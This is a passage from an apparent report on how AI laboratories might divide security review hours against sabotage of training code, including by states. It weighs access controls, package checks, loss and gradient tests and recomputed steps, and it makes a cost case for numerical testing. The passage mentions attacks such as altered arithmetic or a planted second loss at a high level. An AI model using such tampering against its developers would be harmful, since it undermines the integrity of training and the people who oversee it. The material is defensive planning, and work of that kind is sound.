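| Work | Most laboratories | A laboratory that expects state sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials, build machines and approval rules | 40 | 30 |
| Checking and updating outside packages | 20 | 15 |
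| Expert reading of private numerical code | 15 | 20 |
| Tests of loss and gradient values | 10 | 10 |
| Recomputed steps and investigation of mismatches | 5 | 15 |
| Random numbers | 5 | 5 |
| Upstream numerical code | 5 | 5 |

Most laboratories spend 60 hours reviewing access and outside packages because these affect every kind of attack. The other laboratory spends only 45 hours on them, partly because numerical attacks may make up a larger share of the attacks it faces. If 50 of the 100 attackers in the opening example wanted to alter the arithmetic, access rules would still stop 50 attacks, but a test that catches nine out of ten numerical changes could stop 45 by itself.

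The second reason is that a state may recruit an employee who already has access, or steal the accounts of both the author and the approver of a change. Recomputation can expose altered arithmetic no matter who approved it. It works best if a separate team maintains the second implementation, because the attacker then needs help from both teams. Even against a state, laboratories should spend the most review hours on access, because a state that would sabotage a model would usually also like to steal it.

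A laboratory about to begin an unusually large run might temporarily move some review hours from outside packages to its private code, since it can freeze its dependencies until the run is over.

### The case for testing anyway

This division of effort may give too little to numerical tests, because they also catch accidental errors. Developers introduce numerical errors by accident much more often than anyone is known to have planted them, and the same tests can catch both kinds. On this view, a laboratory should test its arithmetic thoroughly even if it thinks sabotage is very unlikely.

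The sums involved support this. Suppose the tests cost $200,000 a year and the laboratory carries out one training run a year at a cost of $78 million, the estimate for GPT-4. To pay for themselves, the tests need to save an average of

$200,000 / $78,000,000 ≈ 0.26%

of the cost of the run. A one-in-ten chance of preventing an error that would waste 2.6% of it is enough. Much larger errors do occur, as DeepSpeed's users discovered. A laboratory that trains only small models might not recover the cost, though it could still afford a few tests of the loss.

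This argument is strongest for checks of loss values, gradients and recomputed steps, which can reveal many kinds of mistake. It is weaker for signed graphs, because developers seldom add a second loss by accident, and for continuous testing of random numbers, which would have to find many errors to justify doubling the training time. A laboratory could reasonably pay for the first three checks from its engineering budget. For most laboratories, that would free 15 of the 100 hours in the table, and reading private numerical code would be a good use of them.
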